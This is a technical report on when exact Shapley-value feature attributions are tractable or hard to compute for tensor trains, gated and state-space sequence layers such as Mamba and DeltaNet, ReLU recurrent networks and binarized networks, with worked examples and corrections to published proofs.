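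A tensor train stores a large table as a chain of three-index arrays called cores. The core for step $t$ holds one matrix $G_t[\sigma]$ for each symbol $\sigma$, and an entry of the table is a product of matrices between two fixed vectors:

$$T[x_1, \dots, x_n] = c^\top G_n[x_n] \cdots G_1[x_1]\, h_0$$

The sizes of these matrices are the train's bond dimensions. The "not good" network has bond dimension 2, and its core holds four 2 × 2 matrices, or 16 numbers. To look up the text "not not good", we multiply the start vector (0, 1) by one matrix per word. This gives (0, −1), then (0, 1), then (1, 1), so the entry is 1. The train for the trillion-entry table of 20-word texts uses the same 16 numbers at every step.

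### From a recurrent network to a tensor train

Marzouk and colleagues allow second-order networks with additive terms:

$$h_t = A_{x_t}h_{t-1} + Uh_{t-1} + w_{x_t} + b$$

The matrix $U$ and the bias $b$ are the same at every step, and $w_\sigma$ is a separate vector for each symbol. As with first-order networks, an extra unit that always equals 1 turns the update into a single multiplication:

$$\begin{pmatrix} h_t \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} A_{x_t} + U & w_{x_t} + b \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} h_{t-1} \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

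These matrices form the core, which is the same at every step. A tensor has a fixed number of indices, so each train covers sequences of a single length, and a longer sequence needs more copies of the core.

The core printed in the paper lacks the entry that adds $b$ and keeps the extra unit at 1, and restoring it makes the reduction correct. Without this entry, the unit drops to 0 after the first step and later inputs add nothing. The earlier scalar network with $A = 0.5$ and inputs (4, 2, 1) would output 1 instead of 3.

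### The weight chain

We can write a coalition as a string $s$ of $n$ switches, each set to "known" or "missing". The Shapley formula then becomes a single sum over all the settings,

$$\phi_i = \sum_s W_i(s)\,v(s),$$

where $W_i(s)$ is positive if feature $i$ is known and negative if it is missing. The sum has $2^n$ terms, but both $W$ and $v$ have compact tensor trains.

The train for $W$ processes the switches from left to right. Its state records which feature we are explaining and how many features are known so far. Each has $n$ possible values, so the bond dimension is $n^2$.

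The printed weights need a correction. Marzouk and colleagues calculate them from the size of the whole coalition, but Shapley's formula uses the size before $i$ joins. If the coalition contains $i$, the two weights are equal only when it has exactly half of all the features, which is impossible with three features.

| Coalition | Correct weight | Printed weight |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | −1/3 | −1/3 |
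| One other feature | −1/6 | −1/6 |
| Both other features | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| $i$ alone | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| $i$ and one other | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| All three | 1/3 | undefined |

The last weight is undefined because the formula contains the factorial of −1. Skipping step $i$ in the count fixes the construction. The count $k$ of other known features then runs from 0 to $n-1$, so the bond dimension is still $n^2$, and the end vector can supply the weight $k!\,(n-k-1)!/n!$ for each count. *Interaction Tensor SHAP* (Hasegawa and Okada, 2025), which extends the construction to interactions, counts only the other features and gets the correct weights.

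### Switches and contraction

Computing $v(s)$ requires a small array at each step that acts as a switch. It passes the model the actual symbol $x_t$ if the step is known and a symbol sampled from the data distribution if it is missing. The paper's switches use the opposite labels for "known" and "missing" from its weight chain. Combining the two as printed would give each coalition the value of its complement, which would reverse the sign of every attribution even after the weights are corrected.

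The sampled symbols come from a distribution that is itself a tensor train, with matrices $B_t[\sigma]$. At each step, we can sum over the sampled symbol and both positions of the switch, which leaves one matrix:

$$H_t = C_t^{\text{missing}} \otimes N_t + C_t^{\text{known}} \otimes K_t$$

The matrices $C_t$ belong to the weight chain. The matrices $N_t$ for a missing step and $K_t$ for a known step are the same as in the sequential method for hidden Markov inputs, except that $B_t[\sigma]$ replaces $B_\sigma$.

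The product $H_n \cdots H_1$ between the end vectors gives all $n$ attributions, without a sum over coalitions.

In the earlier example with the equally likely sequences $aa$ and $bb$, $N = \mathrm{diag}(3, 1)$, $K = \mathrm{diag}(3, 3)$ and the start vector is (1/2, 1/2). To explain the first symbol of $aa$, step 1 multiplies the start vector by $K - N = \mathrm{diag}(0, 2)$, which gives (0, 1). Step 2 multiplies this by $N$ if the second symbol is missing, which gives (0, 1), or by $K$ if it is known, which gives (0, 3). Each case has weight 1/2, so $\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1 + 3) = 2$, as before.

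### The pairwise scan

A product of matrices does not depend on how we group the multiplications, so we don't have to start at one end of the chain. In the first round, processors multiply neighbouring matrices in pairs ($H_2H_1$, $H_4H_3$ and so on) at the same time. In each later round, they multiply the results in pairs. A chain of 1,000 matrices shrinks to 500, then 250, and reaches a single matrix after ten rounds.

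The work within each matrix multiplication can also be done in parallel. Processors can multiply all the entries at once and then add the products in pairs, which takes a number of rounds logarithmic in the matrix size. If the model has bond dimension $d$ and the input distribution has bond dimension $p$, the total time is on the order of $\log n \cdot \log(ndp)$. For $n = 1{,}000$ steps, $d = 100$ and independent inputs ($p = 1$), this is about 180 sequential operations.

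Marzouk and colleagues prove that computing interventional Shapley values is in NC² when the model and the distribution are both tensor trains. NC² contains the problems that circuits of depth $O(\log^2 n)$ can solve, where $n$ is the input's size and depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that depend on one another. It is part of NC, the class of problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in polylogarithmic time, meaning time bounded by a power of $\log n$. Membership in NC² is a stronger result than a polynomial-time algorithm, because every problem in NC can be solved in polynomial time, but most researchers believe that some problems solvable in polynomial time are not in NC.

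### Processor counts

The theorem requires a very large number of processors, on the order of $n^5dp$ according to Marzouk and colleagues. The factor is $n^5$ because each matrix splits into $n$ blocks, one for each feature to explain, and each block covers $n$ possible counts. Multiplying two such matrices takes $n \cdot n^3$ operations for the counts alone, and the first round multiplies $n/2$ pairs. But standard multiplication of the $dp \times dp$ parts takes $(dp)^3$ operations, so the bound should be $n^5d^3p^3$.

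For a sequence of 1,000 steps, $n^5$ is $10^{15}$. With $d = 100$ and independent inputs, the corrected bound is $10^{21}$ processors, but a graphics processor has at most tens of thousands of arithmetic units. With fewer processors than the theorem assumes, each must do the work of many in turn. The sequential method needs about 20 billion multiplications for the same problem, so one processor running it would finish millions of times faster than 10,000 processors running the parallel algorithm.

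Combining the scan with the integral from the sequential method reduces the work. The integral needs no counter, so its matrices have only $dp$ rows, and its $\lceil n/2 \rceil$ nodes can be calculated independently. A scan that keeps the partial products from both ends of the chain gives the effect of revealing every step. This takes on the order of $n^2d^3p^3$ operations in total, or $10^{12}$ in the example, a billion times fewer than before. *QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) derives the integral for tensor networks and notes that the pairwise scan also works for chains of matrices.

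If the state is a single number, processing $n$ steps and $m$ nodes in parallel takes on the order of $nm/\log(nm)$ processors. For 1,000 steps and 500 nodes, this is roughly 26,000, which is within the range of current hardware. For larger states, a practical compromise is to run the 500 nodes in parallel, like a batch of 500 sequences, and process each node's steps in order. This keeps the total at 20 billion multiplications.

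### Models covered by the theorem

The NC² result extends to any model that parallel processors can quickly convert into a tensor train. Marzouk and colleagues list linear models, linear recurrent networks, decision trees and tree ensembles as examples. They also convert binarized neural networks of limited width.

For linear regression, the theorem is correct but unnecessary, because $n$ processors can compute $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$ in two operations once the means are available. The paper also describes linear regression as a recurrent network with $U$ equal to the identity, which would give every position the same weights. A tensor train avoids this restriction because its cores can differ between steps.

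A decision tree can be written as a tensor train with one state per leaf. Each core is a diagonal matrix that sets a leaf's entry to 0 if the feature's value violates one of the leaf's conditions. In the earlier rain example, a temperature of 20 rules out leaf D, so the state becomes (1, 1, 1, 0). The cloudless sky then rules out A, and a wind speed of 6 rules out B. The end vector contains the leaf values, so the output is 0.4, the value of leaf C. The features can be in any order.

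For a tree ensemble, processors can handle all the trees at once and add up their attributions in pairs. The paper says its framework also captures majority voting, but it defines an ensemble's output as a weighted sum of the trees' outputs. Applying a threshold to that sum makes computing the attributions NP-hard, as the earlier reduction from 3-SAT shows.

### Distributions covered by the theorem

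The theorem admits every distribution with a tensor train of manageable size, which includes the following.

| Distribution | Bond dimension |
|---|---|
| Single reference input | 1 |
| Independent features | 1 |
| Markov chain | Number of symbols |
| Hidden Markov model | Number of hidden states |
| Data set | Number of distinct rows |
| Born machine | Square of the underlying train's bond dimension |

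A Born machine is a quantum-inspired model in which the probability of a sequence is proportional to the square of the corresponding entry of a tensor train. The first row of the table covers baseline Shapley values. The theorem does not cover conditional Shapley values. These are #P-hard to compute for hidden Markov models, so extending the theorem to them would contradict standard conjectures.

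The model and the distribution must use the same feature order, which can greatly affect the bond dimension. For example, if the first ten of 20 bits are fair and independent and the last ten copy them in the same order, the state must store ten bits at the halfway point, which requires a bond dimension of 1,024. If each copy instead comes directly after its original, the state never stores more than one bit, so a bond dimension of 2 is enough.

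### General tensor networks

Marzouk and colleagues prove that computing interventional values is #P-hard for general tensor networks, which can join their tensors in any pattern. Their proof encodes a logical formula whose clauses must all be true. Each clause becomes a small tensor train that reads the variables in order and records whether any of them has made the clause true. These trains form the rows of a grid, and each column corresponds to one variable. A copy tensor in each column, which is 1 if all its indices are equal and 0 otherwise, gives every row the same value for that variable.

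The network outputs 1 if the assignment satisfies every clause and 0 otherwise, and its size grows in proportion to the number of clauses times the number of variables. By the earlier argument from efficiency, its Shapley values determine the number of assignments that satisfy the formula, which is #P-hard to compute.

The output is easy to compute for any single assignment, because the value of each variable is fixed and each row can be computed separately. Averaging over assignments is hard because it links all the rows. We could merge each column into one core and turn the grid into a chain, but the state would have to record the status of every clause, which takes $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, values for 50 clauses.

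The amount of computation generally depends on how much information must pass between parts of the network. Cutting a chain between two steps breaks one bond, while cutting the grid between two columns breaks one bond per clause, and the dimensions of those bonds multiply. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2025) calls the largest such product the maximal cut rank. A chain therefore helps only if its bond dimensions stay small. Any table can be written as a tensor train, but some tables need exponentially large cores.

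### Implementations and later work

Marzouk and colleagues present a theoretical result, without code or timings. Heidari and colleagues implemented a related method, TN-SHAP, for tensor trains and tree-shaped tensor networks. To explain feature $i$, TN-SHAP sets every other feature's input to the missing vector plus $t$ times the known vector. The effect of feature $i$ is then a polynomial in $t$, and the coefficient of $t^k$ is the sum of the feature's marginal contributions to all coalitions of size $k$. The program evaluates the polynomial at $n$ points and solves a linear system for the coefficients. Computing all the attributions takes $2n^2$ runs of the network.

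Reported speedups over KernelSHAP-IQ, which estimates interactions by sampling, range from 25 to 1,000 times at comparable accuracy. As with automata extracted from neural networks, the attributions are exact for the tensor network but approximate for any model it is a surrogate for. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) extends the approach to networks with a graph structure.

Mohammadi and colleagues point out that solving for the coefficients can amplify rounding errors exponentially as the number of features grows. Integrating the polynomial directly avoids this problem and needs half as many points. They published code and timings for models whose output is a product of one number per feature, or a sum of such products. In one test, they explained a survival model with 396,065 features, each of which multiplies a patient's risk by some factor. The exact calculation used 198,033 points and took 311 seconds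 per patient on a graphics processor, not counting the time to construct the points.

Allowing an error of one in a million reduced this to between 41 and 53 nodes and 0.36 seconds. The program calculates a sufficient number of nodes in advance from the factors, and it needs few when most factors are close to 1. For long products, it adds logarithms to keep the numbers within the computer's range. This doesn't work for chains of matrices, so Mohammadi and colleagues suggest rescaling each matrix and recording the scale separately.

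Other work uses tensor trains for interactions between features. The interaction of features $i$ and $j$, given a coalition $S$ that contains neither, is

$$v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S).$$

Hasegawa and Okada study the Shapley–Taylor index, which averages such differences over the orders in which features can be revealed. They prove that computing the index for interactions of any fixed size is in NC² for tensor trains and #P-hard for general tensor networks. *TT-FSI* (2026) uses tensor trains for another interaction measure, the Faithful Shapley index.

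## State-space and gated layers in current sequence models

Several language models released in 2025 and 2026 contain linear recurrent layers, usually alongside ordinary attention. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (Steifer, 2026) describes Qwen3-Next as a 48-layer model that alternates runs of Gated DeltaNet blocks with attention blocks. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen3.5-9B, a later hybrid with the same kind of recurrence. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) cites IBM's Granite 4.0, Nemotron-H and Kimi Linear as further examples.

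Exact Shapley values are tractable to compute for a single layer of this kind, but can become intractable with just two stacked layers. The layer equations and the tractability theorem for weighted automata come from published papers. The Shapley formulas for particular layers, the hardness argument for two layers and the small numerical examples were derived for this report.

### Time-invariant layers

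A state-space layer starts from a system in continuous time, $h'(t) = Ah(t) + Bx(t)$, and converts it to discrete steps:

$$h_t = \bar A h_{t-1} + \bar B x_t, \qquad y_t = C h_t + D x_t$$

S4, the best-known layer of this type, uses the same matrices at every step. The linear recurrent unit (LRU) of Orvieto and colleagues has the same form but trains a diagonal matrix $\bar A$ directly. Apart from the term $Dx_t$, both layers are first-order linear recurrent networks, so the earlier attribution formula applies with $C$, $\bar A$ and $\bar B$ as its matrices. The extra term adds $D(x_n - \mu_n)$ to the attribution of the last step.

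Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) prove in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* that S4 and two related layers, DSS and S5, mix the steps of a sequence with fixed coefficients.

### One selective layer

Mamba makes the matrices depend on the current token, meaning the word, word fragment or image patch that the model reads at that step. Linear maps of the token give $B_t$, $C_t$ and a number $s_t$, which determines a step size $\Delta_t$:

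$$\Delta_t = \log(1 + e^{s_t}), \qquad \bar A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A), \qquad \bar B_t = \Delta_t B_t$$

$$h_t = \bar A_t h_{t-1} + \bar B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t + D x_t$$

The matrix $A$ is diagonal with negative entries. A large step size therefore erases most of the old state and gives the current token a large weight, while a step size near zero makes the layer skip the token.

These formulas contain exponentials and logarithms, but they depend only on the current token. The old state still enters the update linearly, so adding a constant unit, as for first-order networks, turns the update into multiplication by a single matrix. This matrix is built from $\bar A_t$ and $\bar B_t x_t$, so it also depends only on the current token.

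The output also depends on the current token through $C_t$. Substituting the update gives $y_t = C_t\bar A_t h_{t-1} + (C_t\bar B_t + D)x_t$, which is linear in the old state, so one more unit can hold $y_t$. The layer is then a second-order linear network with one matrix per token in the vocabulary. The theorem by Marzouk and colleagues on weighted automata covers this network if we round the exponentials to rational numbers, as computers already do.

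The integral from the sequential method gives the attributions. Because $\bar A_t$ is diagonal, the coordinates of the state evolve separately, so computing all attributions takes on the order of $n^2d$ steps instead of $n^2d^2$. For interventional values, we must average the matrices over the possible tokens, because this average differs from the matrix of the average embedding when the gates are nonlinear. The players must also be whole tokens, because the coordinates of one embedding interact through the gates.

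### Linear attention

Attention layers compute three vectors from each token: a key $k_t$, a value $v_t$ and a query $q_t$. Unnormalised linear attention stores the values in a matrix, indexed by their keys, and reads the matrix with the query:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad y_t = S_t q_t$$

*SEMA* (2025) compares this recurrence with Mamba's and identifies part of Mamba's unrolled output as causal attention without the normalising term. *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023) gives parameters that make gated recurrent networks compute linear attention exactly.

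Suppose the model's score is $c^\top y_n$, read at the last position. With $u_j = (c^\top v_j)\,k_j$, the score is

$$c^\top y_n = u_n^\top q_n + \sum_{j<n} u_j^\top q_n.$$

Each term in the sum involves one earlier token and the last token, so this is a model of order 2, and earlier tokens never interact with each other. A pairwise interaction splits equally, which gives a closed form for baseline values, and for interventional values if the tokens are independent. Writing a bar for the reference or average of a quantity, we get

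$$\phi_j = \tfrac12\,(u_j - \bar u_j)^\top(q_n + \bar q_n) \quad\text{for } j<n,$$

$$\phi_n = u_n^\top q_n - \overline{u_n^\top q_n} + \tfrac12 \sum_{j<n}(u_j + \bar u_j)^\top(q_n - \bar q_n).$$

If the last token is the same in every input, such as a fixed marker where the classifier's output is computed, then $\bar q_n = q_n$. The model is then additive, and the Shapley value of each earlier token is $(u_j - \bar u_j)^\top q_n$.

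Some versions of linear attention divide the output by $\sum_j k_j^\top q_n$. Every token then changes the denominator, and the pairwise formula fails.

### Delta-rule layers

Linear attention never erases anything, so two values stored under the same key add up. DeltaNet first removes some of what the matrix holds under the current key:

$$S_t = S_{t-1}\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top, \qquad y_t = S_t q_t$$

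If the key has length 1 and the write strength $\beta_t$ is 1, the new value completely replaces the old one. Gated DeltaNet also multiplies $S_{t-1}$ by a retention gate $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1. To explain a score $c^\top y_n$, we need only the vector $z_t = S_t^\top c$, which follows

$$z_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\,z_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(c^\top v_t)\,k_t.$$

The coefficients depend only on the current token, so a single layer is again a second-order linear network once we add the constant unit. With keys and values of 128 numbers each, the calculation tracks 128 numbers instead of the 16,384 in the matrix. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026), from NVIDIA, separates erasing from writing. The same argument applies to any such variant if every gate depends only on the current token.

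A two-token example shows how the layers differ. The first token writes 4, the second writes 1, and the readout is the same for every input. The baseline token neither writes nor erases anything. In the time-invariant layer, the state halves at every step, while in the selective layer, only the second token halves it. In DeltaNet, both tokens use the same key, with $\beta = 1$.

| Layer | Output | First token | Second token |
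|---|---|---|---|
| Time-invariant | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Selective | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Linear attention | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| DeltaNet | 1 | 2 | −1 |

In the selective layer, revealing the second token before the first raises the output by 1, while revealing it after the first lowers the output from 4 to 3, so the second token's average contribution is zero. In DeltaNet, the corresponding contributions are 1 and −3.

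### The short convolution

In the original Mamba block, a convolution first mixes each token with the few tokens just before it, and the result passes through the activation function SiLU, $x\,\sigma(x)$. The block computes its gates from this output rather than from the raw token, so with a convolution of width 4, the gates depend on the current token and the previous three.

This only enlarges the state. For baseline values, each of the previous three tokens is either the actual token or the reference, so there are $2^3 = 8$ cases. Keeping one copy of the state for each case restores the second-order form and takes about eight times the computation. Averaging the baseline values over a background sample then gives interventional values. Tracking the previous tokens directly would require far more copies, since a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about $10^{14}$ combinations of three.

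*LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) treats this SiLU as an obstacle because it prevents writing the layer's output as a sum of one vector per token. Shapley values don't require such a sum. Computing them only requires evaluating the layer on mixtures of actual and reference tokens, and the SiLU output is well defined for each mixture.

### What a full model adds

Some other components also cause no difficulty in a one-layer model. Normalising the embeddings before the recurrence acts on each token separately. An output gate multiplies the layer's output by a function of the current token, so at the last position it only changes the readout, as $C_n$ does. Difficulties arise when a nonlinear function is applied to the output of a recurrence, because that output depends on all the tokens so far.

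An activation function between layers has this effect even if the layers are time-invariant, because it acts on a weighted sum of all earlier inputs, as the logistic function does in logistic regression. Normalisation divides the layer's output by its overall size, which every token can change. In an upper layer, an output gate multiplies two quantities that both depend on the prefix. If the gate were linear, a Kronecker product of the state with itself could represent the result, but the state would grow from $d$ to $d^2$ numbers, and would grow again at each further gated layer. Mamba applies SiLU to its gate, so the Kronecker product can't represent the result.

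Gates that depend on the prefix are enough to make the problem hard on their own. If the entry of $A$ is −1, the retention factor is exactly a logistic function:

$$\exp\bigl(-\log(1+e^{s})\bigr) = \frac{1}{1+e^{s}} = \sigma(-s)$$

Two selective layers can together compute a logistic regression on the tokens, up to a constant factor. The first layer computes a weighted sum of the earlier tokens and outputs it only at a fixed final token. The second layer keeps a constant in its state until the final token, where it multiplies the constant by $\sigma(-s)$ and writes nothing new. Here $s$ is the weighted sum plus a bias. Computing exact interventional Shapley values for such networks is therefore #P-hard by Van den Broeck and colleagues' result, even with independent tokens and no activation function, normalisation or output gate between the layers.

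A trained model may never use its gates in this way, but under the standard conjectures no polynomial-time method can work for all stacked selective layers. Hybrid models add softmax attention, which exponentiates its scores and normalises them. *Who Asks, Who Answers* found that in these models the linear-attention layers help build the query that softmax attention uses to look up information. These recurrent layers therefore influence which tokens the attention layers read, and explaining the two kinds of layer separately would miss this effect.

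### Attribution with fixed gates

Most attribution methods for these models avoid the problem by holding the gates at their values for the actual input. The layer is then linear, and Ali and colleagues write the influence of token $j$ on output $i$ as an entry of a "hidden attention" matrix:

$$\tilde\alpha_{ij} = C_i\,\bar A_i \cdots \bar A_{j+1}\,\bar B_j$$

The products $\tilde\alpha_{nj}x_j$ add up to the output, apart from the term $Dx_n$, but they are not Shapley values. In the selective example they are 2 and 1, while the Shapley values are 3 and 0. The two differ because the second token's product counts what that token writes to the state but not what it erases.

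Ali and colleagues tested maps built from these matrices on ImageNet images by removing the most relevant pixels first and measuring the remaining accuracy, so lower scores are better. Their best method scored 16.6 for a Mamba classifier, and its counterpart for a transformer of similar size scored 15.4. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Zimerman, Ali and Wolf, 2024) includes more of the block in the matrix, reports better results than the first version, and extends the approach to RWKV and other gated networks.

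*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) passes relevance scores backwards through the network and requires each layer to preserve their total. Ordinary gradient times input violates this requirement at the SiLU functions, the selective recurrence and the output gate. MambaLRP treats the gates of the recurrence, the logistic factor in SiLU and half of each gated product as constants. For a selective layer on its own, it divides relevance among the inputs in the same way as hidden attention.

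Their test compares the results of removing the least relevant features first and removing the most relevant first. A larger gap between the two is better. On ImageNet, MambaLRP scored 4.715 and the best hidden-attention method scored 2.676. MambaLRP's score fell to 0.144 without the rule for the recurrence, but dropping the rule for SiLU or for the output gate left it above 4.

The ranking of methods changes with the test. Pitorro and Treviso used a copying task, where the correct source of every output token is known. On the first version of Mamba, MambaLRP had an average precision of 0.22, compared with 0.36 for hidden attention and 0.47 for the best variant of LaTIM. On Mamba-2, LaTIM reached 0.86 and hidden attention 0.49. LaTIM's split is approximate because of the SiLU after the convolution. Retraining the model without the SiLU makes the split exact and, Pitorro and Treviso report,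 does not reduce task performance.

*READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty et al., 2026) applies the fixed-gate split to video classifiers. It computes the split at the position used for the classifier's prediction and redistributes each token's credit to correct for the convolution. The split is exact within a block but approximate across blocks. In a test on 300 video clips, MambaLRP gave the first frame the highest relevance in 67% of clips and READ did so in 28%, compared with about 6% expected by chance. On instructional videos, READ was better than MambaLRP at identifying relevant frames but worse at identifying relevant regions within frames. A streaming version of READ needs 0.06 GB of additional memory, compared with 7 GB for a fast implementation of MambaLRP.

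### Attribution that includes the gates

Two methods from 2026 compare the input with a reference and also credit changes in the gates. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) uses a local Shapley rule to split the effect of each multiplication inside an image classifier between its factors. If both factors change, each gets the effect of its own change plus half of their interaction. In the two-token selective example, this rule gives the exact values, 3 and 0.

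With more steps, the local rules no longer add up to Shapley values, as Kakati and Puhan acknowledge. In the earlier example, three inputs multiplied the state by 2, 3 and 2.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local rule at each step | 3 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Shapley value | 3.167 | 4.667 | 3.167 |

Both rows add up to 11. But the local rule gives the first and third steps different shares even though they play identical roles, which violates the symmetry axiom.

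In DeltaTrace, Liang and colleagues use similar rules for attention and Gated DeltaNet. They measure how much the log-probability of a fixed response changes when a neutral token masks part of the prompt, then divide that change among the masked tokens. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass. On Qwen3.5-9B, DeltaTrace outperformed the earlier FlashTrace on 9 of 13 tasks by one deletion score and on 12 by another.

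On 1,000 ImageNet images, MambaLIFT scored 4.16 and MambaLRP 3.88 when the test replaced pixels with the mean colour. When it used blurred pixels instead, the advantage nearly disappeared. Kakati and Puhan also checked whether the credit assigned to a component predicts the effect of removing it. With noise images as the reference, MambaLIFT attributed 30% of the score difference to information carried forward in the recurrent state, but blocking that information raised the score by 29% of the difference.

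## Recurrent and feedforward networks with nonlinear units

Many recurrent networks apply a nonlinear activation function to the whole state at every step. With ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, the update is

$$h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h_{t-1} + v_{x_t}),$$

where each symbol $\sigma$ has a fixed vector $v_\sigma$. Without the ReLU, this would be a first-order linear network, and the one-line formula would give its Shapley values. With the ReLU, Marzouk and colleagues prove that computing exact interventional values is NP-hard, even if the symbols are independent.

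The linear methods work because a linear update lets us replace a missing input with its average. This doesn't work in general for a ReLU. For example, if a unit receives −1 or 1 with equal probability, its average input is 0 and ReLU(0) = 0, but its average output is 1/2. Computing the exact average may require considering every state the network can reach, and there can be $2^t$ of them after $t$ binary symbols.

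### The closest-string reduction

The proof concerns networks that output 0 or 1. If the symbols are uniformly random, the interventional values sum to $f(x) - P(f = 1)$ by efficiency, so they determine whether any sequence of length $n$ makes the network output 1.

That question can encode the closest-string problem, which is NP-hard. The problem is to decide, given $m$ reference strings of length $n$ and a number $k$, whether some string is within Hamming distance $k$ of every reference string, meaning that it differs from each in at most $k$ positions.

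The network reads a candidate string and computes its distance from every reference string. $W$ and the vectors $v_\sigma$ are the same at every step, so they don't indicate which position the network is reading. Marzouk and colleagues therefore use a row of $n$ units for each reference string $w$. At each step, every unit passes its value to the next unit in the row, and unit $l$ adds 1 if the current symbol differs from the $l$-th symbol of $w$. A count that starts in the first unit at the first step moves along with the reading position, so it compares each symbol with the one at the same position in $w$. The other counts are out of step and never affect the output.

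The last unit in the row also subtracts $k$, with the help of an extra unit that always equals 1. After $n$ steps it holds $\mathrm{ReLU}(d - k)$, where $d$ is the distance from $w$. The network outputs 1 if

$$\tfrac12 - \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{ReLU}(d_i - k) \ge 0.$$

Distances are whole numbers, so this holds exactly when every $d_i$ is at most $k$.

For example, let the reference strings be 000, 011 and 110, with $k = 1$.

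| Candidate | Distances | Excess over 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 010 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 000 | 0, 2, 2 | 0, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 111 | 3, 1, 1 | 2, 0, 0 | 0 |

Of the eight possible strings, only 010 gives an output of 1. If all bits are fair, the interventional values for the input 000 are 1/12, −7/24 and 1/12. They add up to −1/8 because one string in eight passes. If we add 101 as a fourth reference string, no string passes, and every attribution is zero.

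The ReLU keeps the distances separate. A linear network could test only a weighted sum of them, so being very close to one reference could make up for being too far from another. For example, suppose the references are 000 and 011, with $k = 1$. The string 000 has distances 0 and 2. It fails because 2 exceeds $k$, even though its average distance is 1.

The printed proof needs two small corrections. The constant unit should start at 1, not the first unit of each row, because otherwise the network would never subtract $k$. The proof also includes the claim that the closest-string problem has a solution if the network never outputs 1, but in that case it has no solution.

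### The ReLU and the output threshold

This network has ReLUs inside and a threshold on its output. Either one is enough to make exact attributions hard.

Adding a threshold to even the simplest linear recurrent network, $h_t = h_{t-1} + x_t$, makes its baseline values hard to compute. If the network outputs 1 when $h_n \ge q$ and 0 otherwise, and the reference is all zeros, its baseline values are those of a weighted majority game in which the inputs are the voting weights. Deciding whether a given baseline value is zero is therefore coNP-hard.

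Interventional values for this network are #P-hard to compute. Suppose input $t$ is either 0 or $k_t$ with equal probability, and compare the thresholds $q$ and $q + 1$. The two average outputs differ by the probability that the inputs add up to exactly $q$, so the attributions for the two thresholds are enough to count the number partitions from the earlier proof for logistic regression. For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, five of the eight subsets have a sum of at least 3 and three have a sum of at least 4, so two add up to exactly 3.

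We can also remove the threshold from the closest-string network and keep only the ReLUs. Let the network read one more symbol, which it ignores, and add a unit that computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(1 - \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{ReLU}(d_i - k)\Bigr)$$

in that extra step. This unit equals 1 if the string passes and 0 otherwise. If the network outputs $z$ directly, its output is linear in its final state, and computing its attributions is still NP-hard.

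Restricting weights and inputs to small whole numbers removes only one of the two sources of hardness. Exact attributions for a thresholded linear network are hard to compute only if its weights or inputs have many digits. When these are small whole numbers, the counting method for weighted majority games computes the attributions quickly. But the closest-string network contains no number larger than $n$, so the same restriction does not make the problem tractable for ReLU networks.

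### Hardness with a single reference input

Marzouk and colleagues prove that baseline Shapley values are coNP-hard to compute for ReLU recurrent networks, although the efficiency argument does not apply to these values. For sigmoid networks, the earlier construction with a single logistic unit rules out a polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. This result extends to tanh units because $\tanh(s) = 2\sigma(2s) - 1$.

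Their ReLU network passes a running total of votes along a row of units and applies a threshold at the end. The total is never negative, so the ReLUs leave it unchanged. The proof therefore shows that the threshold makes Shapley values hard to compute, and the same proof applies to a linear recurrent network with a thresholded output.

A small change to the closest-string network proves the same for ReLUs without a threshold. The unit $z$ now also subtracts 1 if the extra symbol is 0, so it equals 1 only if the string passes and the extra symbol is 1. The input to be explained is all ones, and the reference is all zeros. Each coalition of the first $n$ steps corresponds to a string, and revealing the extra symbol changes the output from 0 to 1 if that string passes. The extra symbol's Shapley value is therefore positive exactly when the closest-string problem has a solution. With the references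 000, 011 and 110, the four attributions are −1/12, 1/12, −1/12 and 1/12. They add up to zero, so the solution can be detected only from the individual values.

Hardness with one reference is a stronger result than hardness for an average, because it also rules out, in the worst case, the workarounds of comparing the input with one typical case or averaging the baseline values over a background sample of a hundred rows. The result carries over to every family of distributions that can put all its probability on a single input, such as data sets, hidden Markov models and independent features, because the interventional values are then baseline values.

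### Binarized networks

In a binarized neural network, all weights and activations are −1 or +1. A neuron multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the results and applies a threshold. Equivalently, it outputs +1 if at least $R$ of its inputs have the same sign as their weights, where $R$ depends on the neuron's bias and normalisation. In their paper on tensor networks, Marzouk and colleagues study how the complexity of interventional values depends on the network's depth, its width and $R$.

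Limiting the depth does not make the problem easier. A binarized network with one hidden layer can encode the closest-string problem, because a neuron with weights $w$ outputs +1 exactly when the input differs from $w$ in at most $n - R$ positions. Each reference string serves as the weights of one hidden neuron, and the output neuron outputs +1 only when all the hidden neurons do. The network therefore outputs +1 for exactly the strings that differ from every reference string in at most $k = n - R$ positions.

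Marzouk and colleagues prove #P-hardness with logical formulas instead. Each hidden neuron represents a clause and is active when at least one of the clause's three literals is true. Their proof connects each of these neurons to only three inputs, although their definition gives every connection a weight of −1 or +1. The proof therefore applies to networks with missing connections, while the closest-string version shows NP-hardness for fully connected networks.

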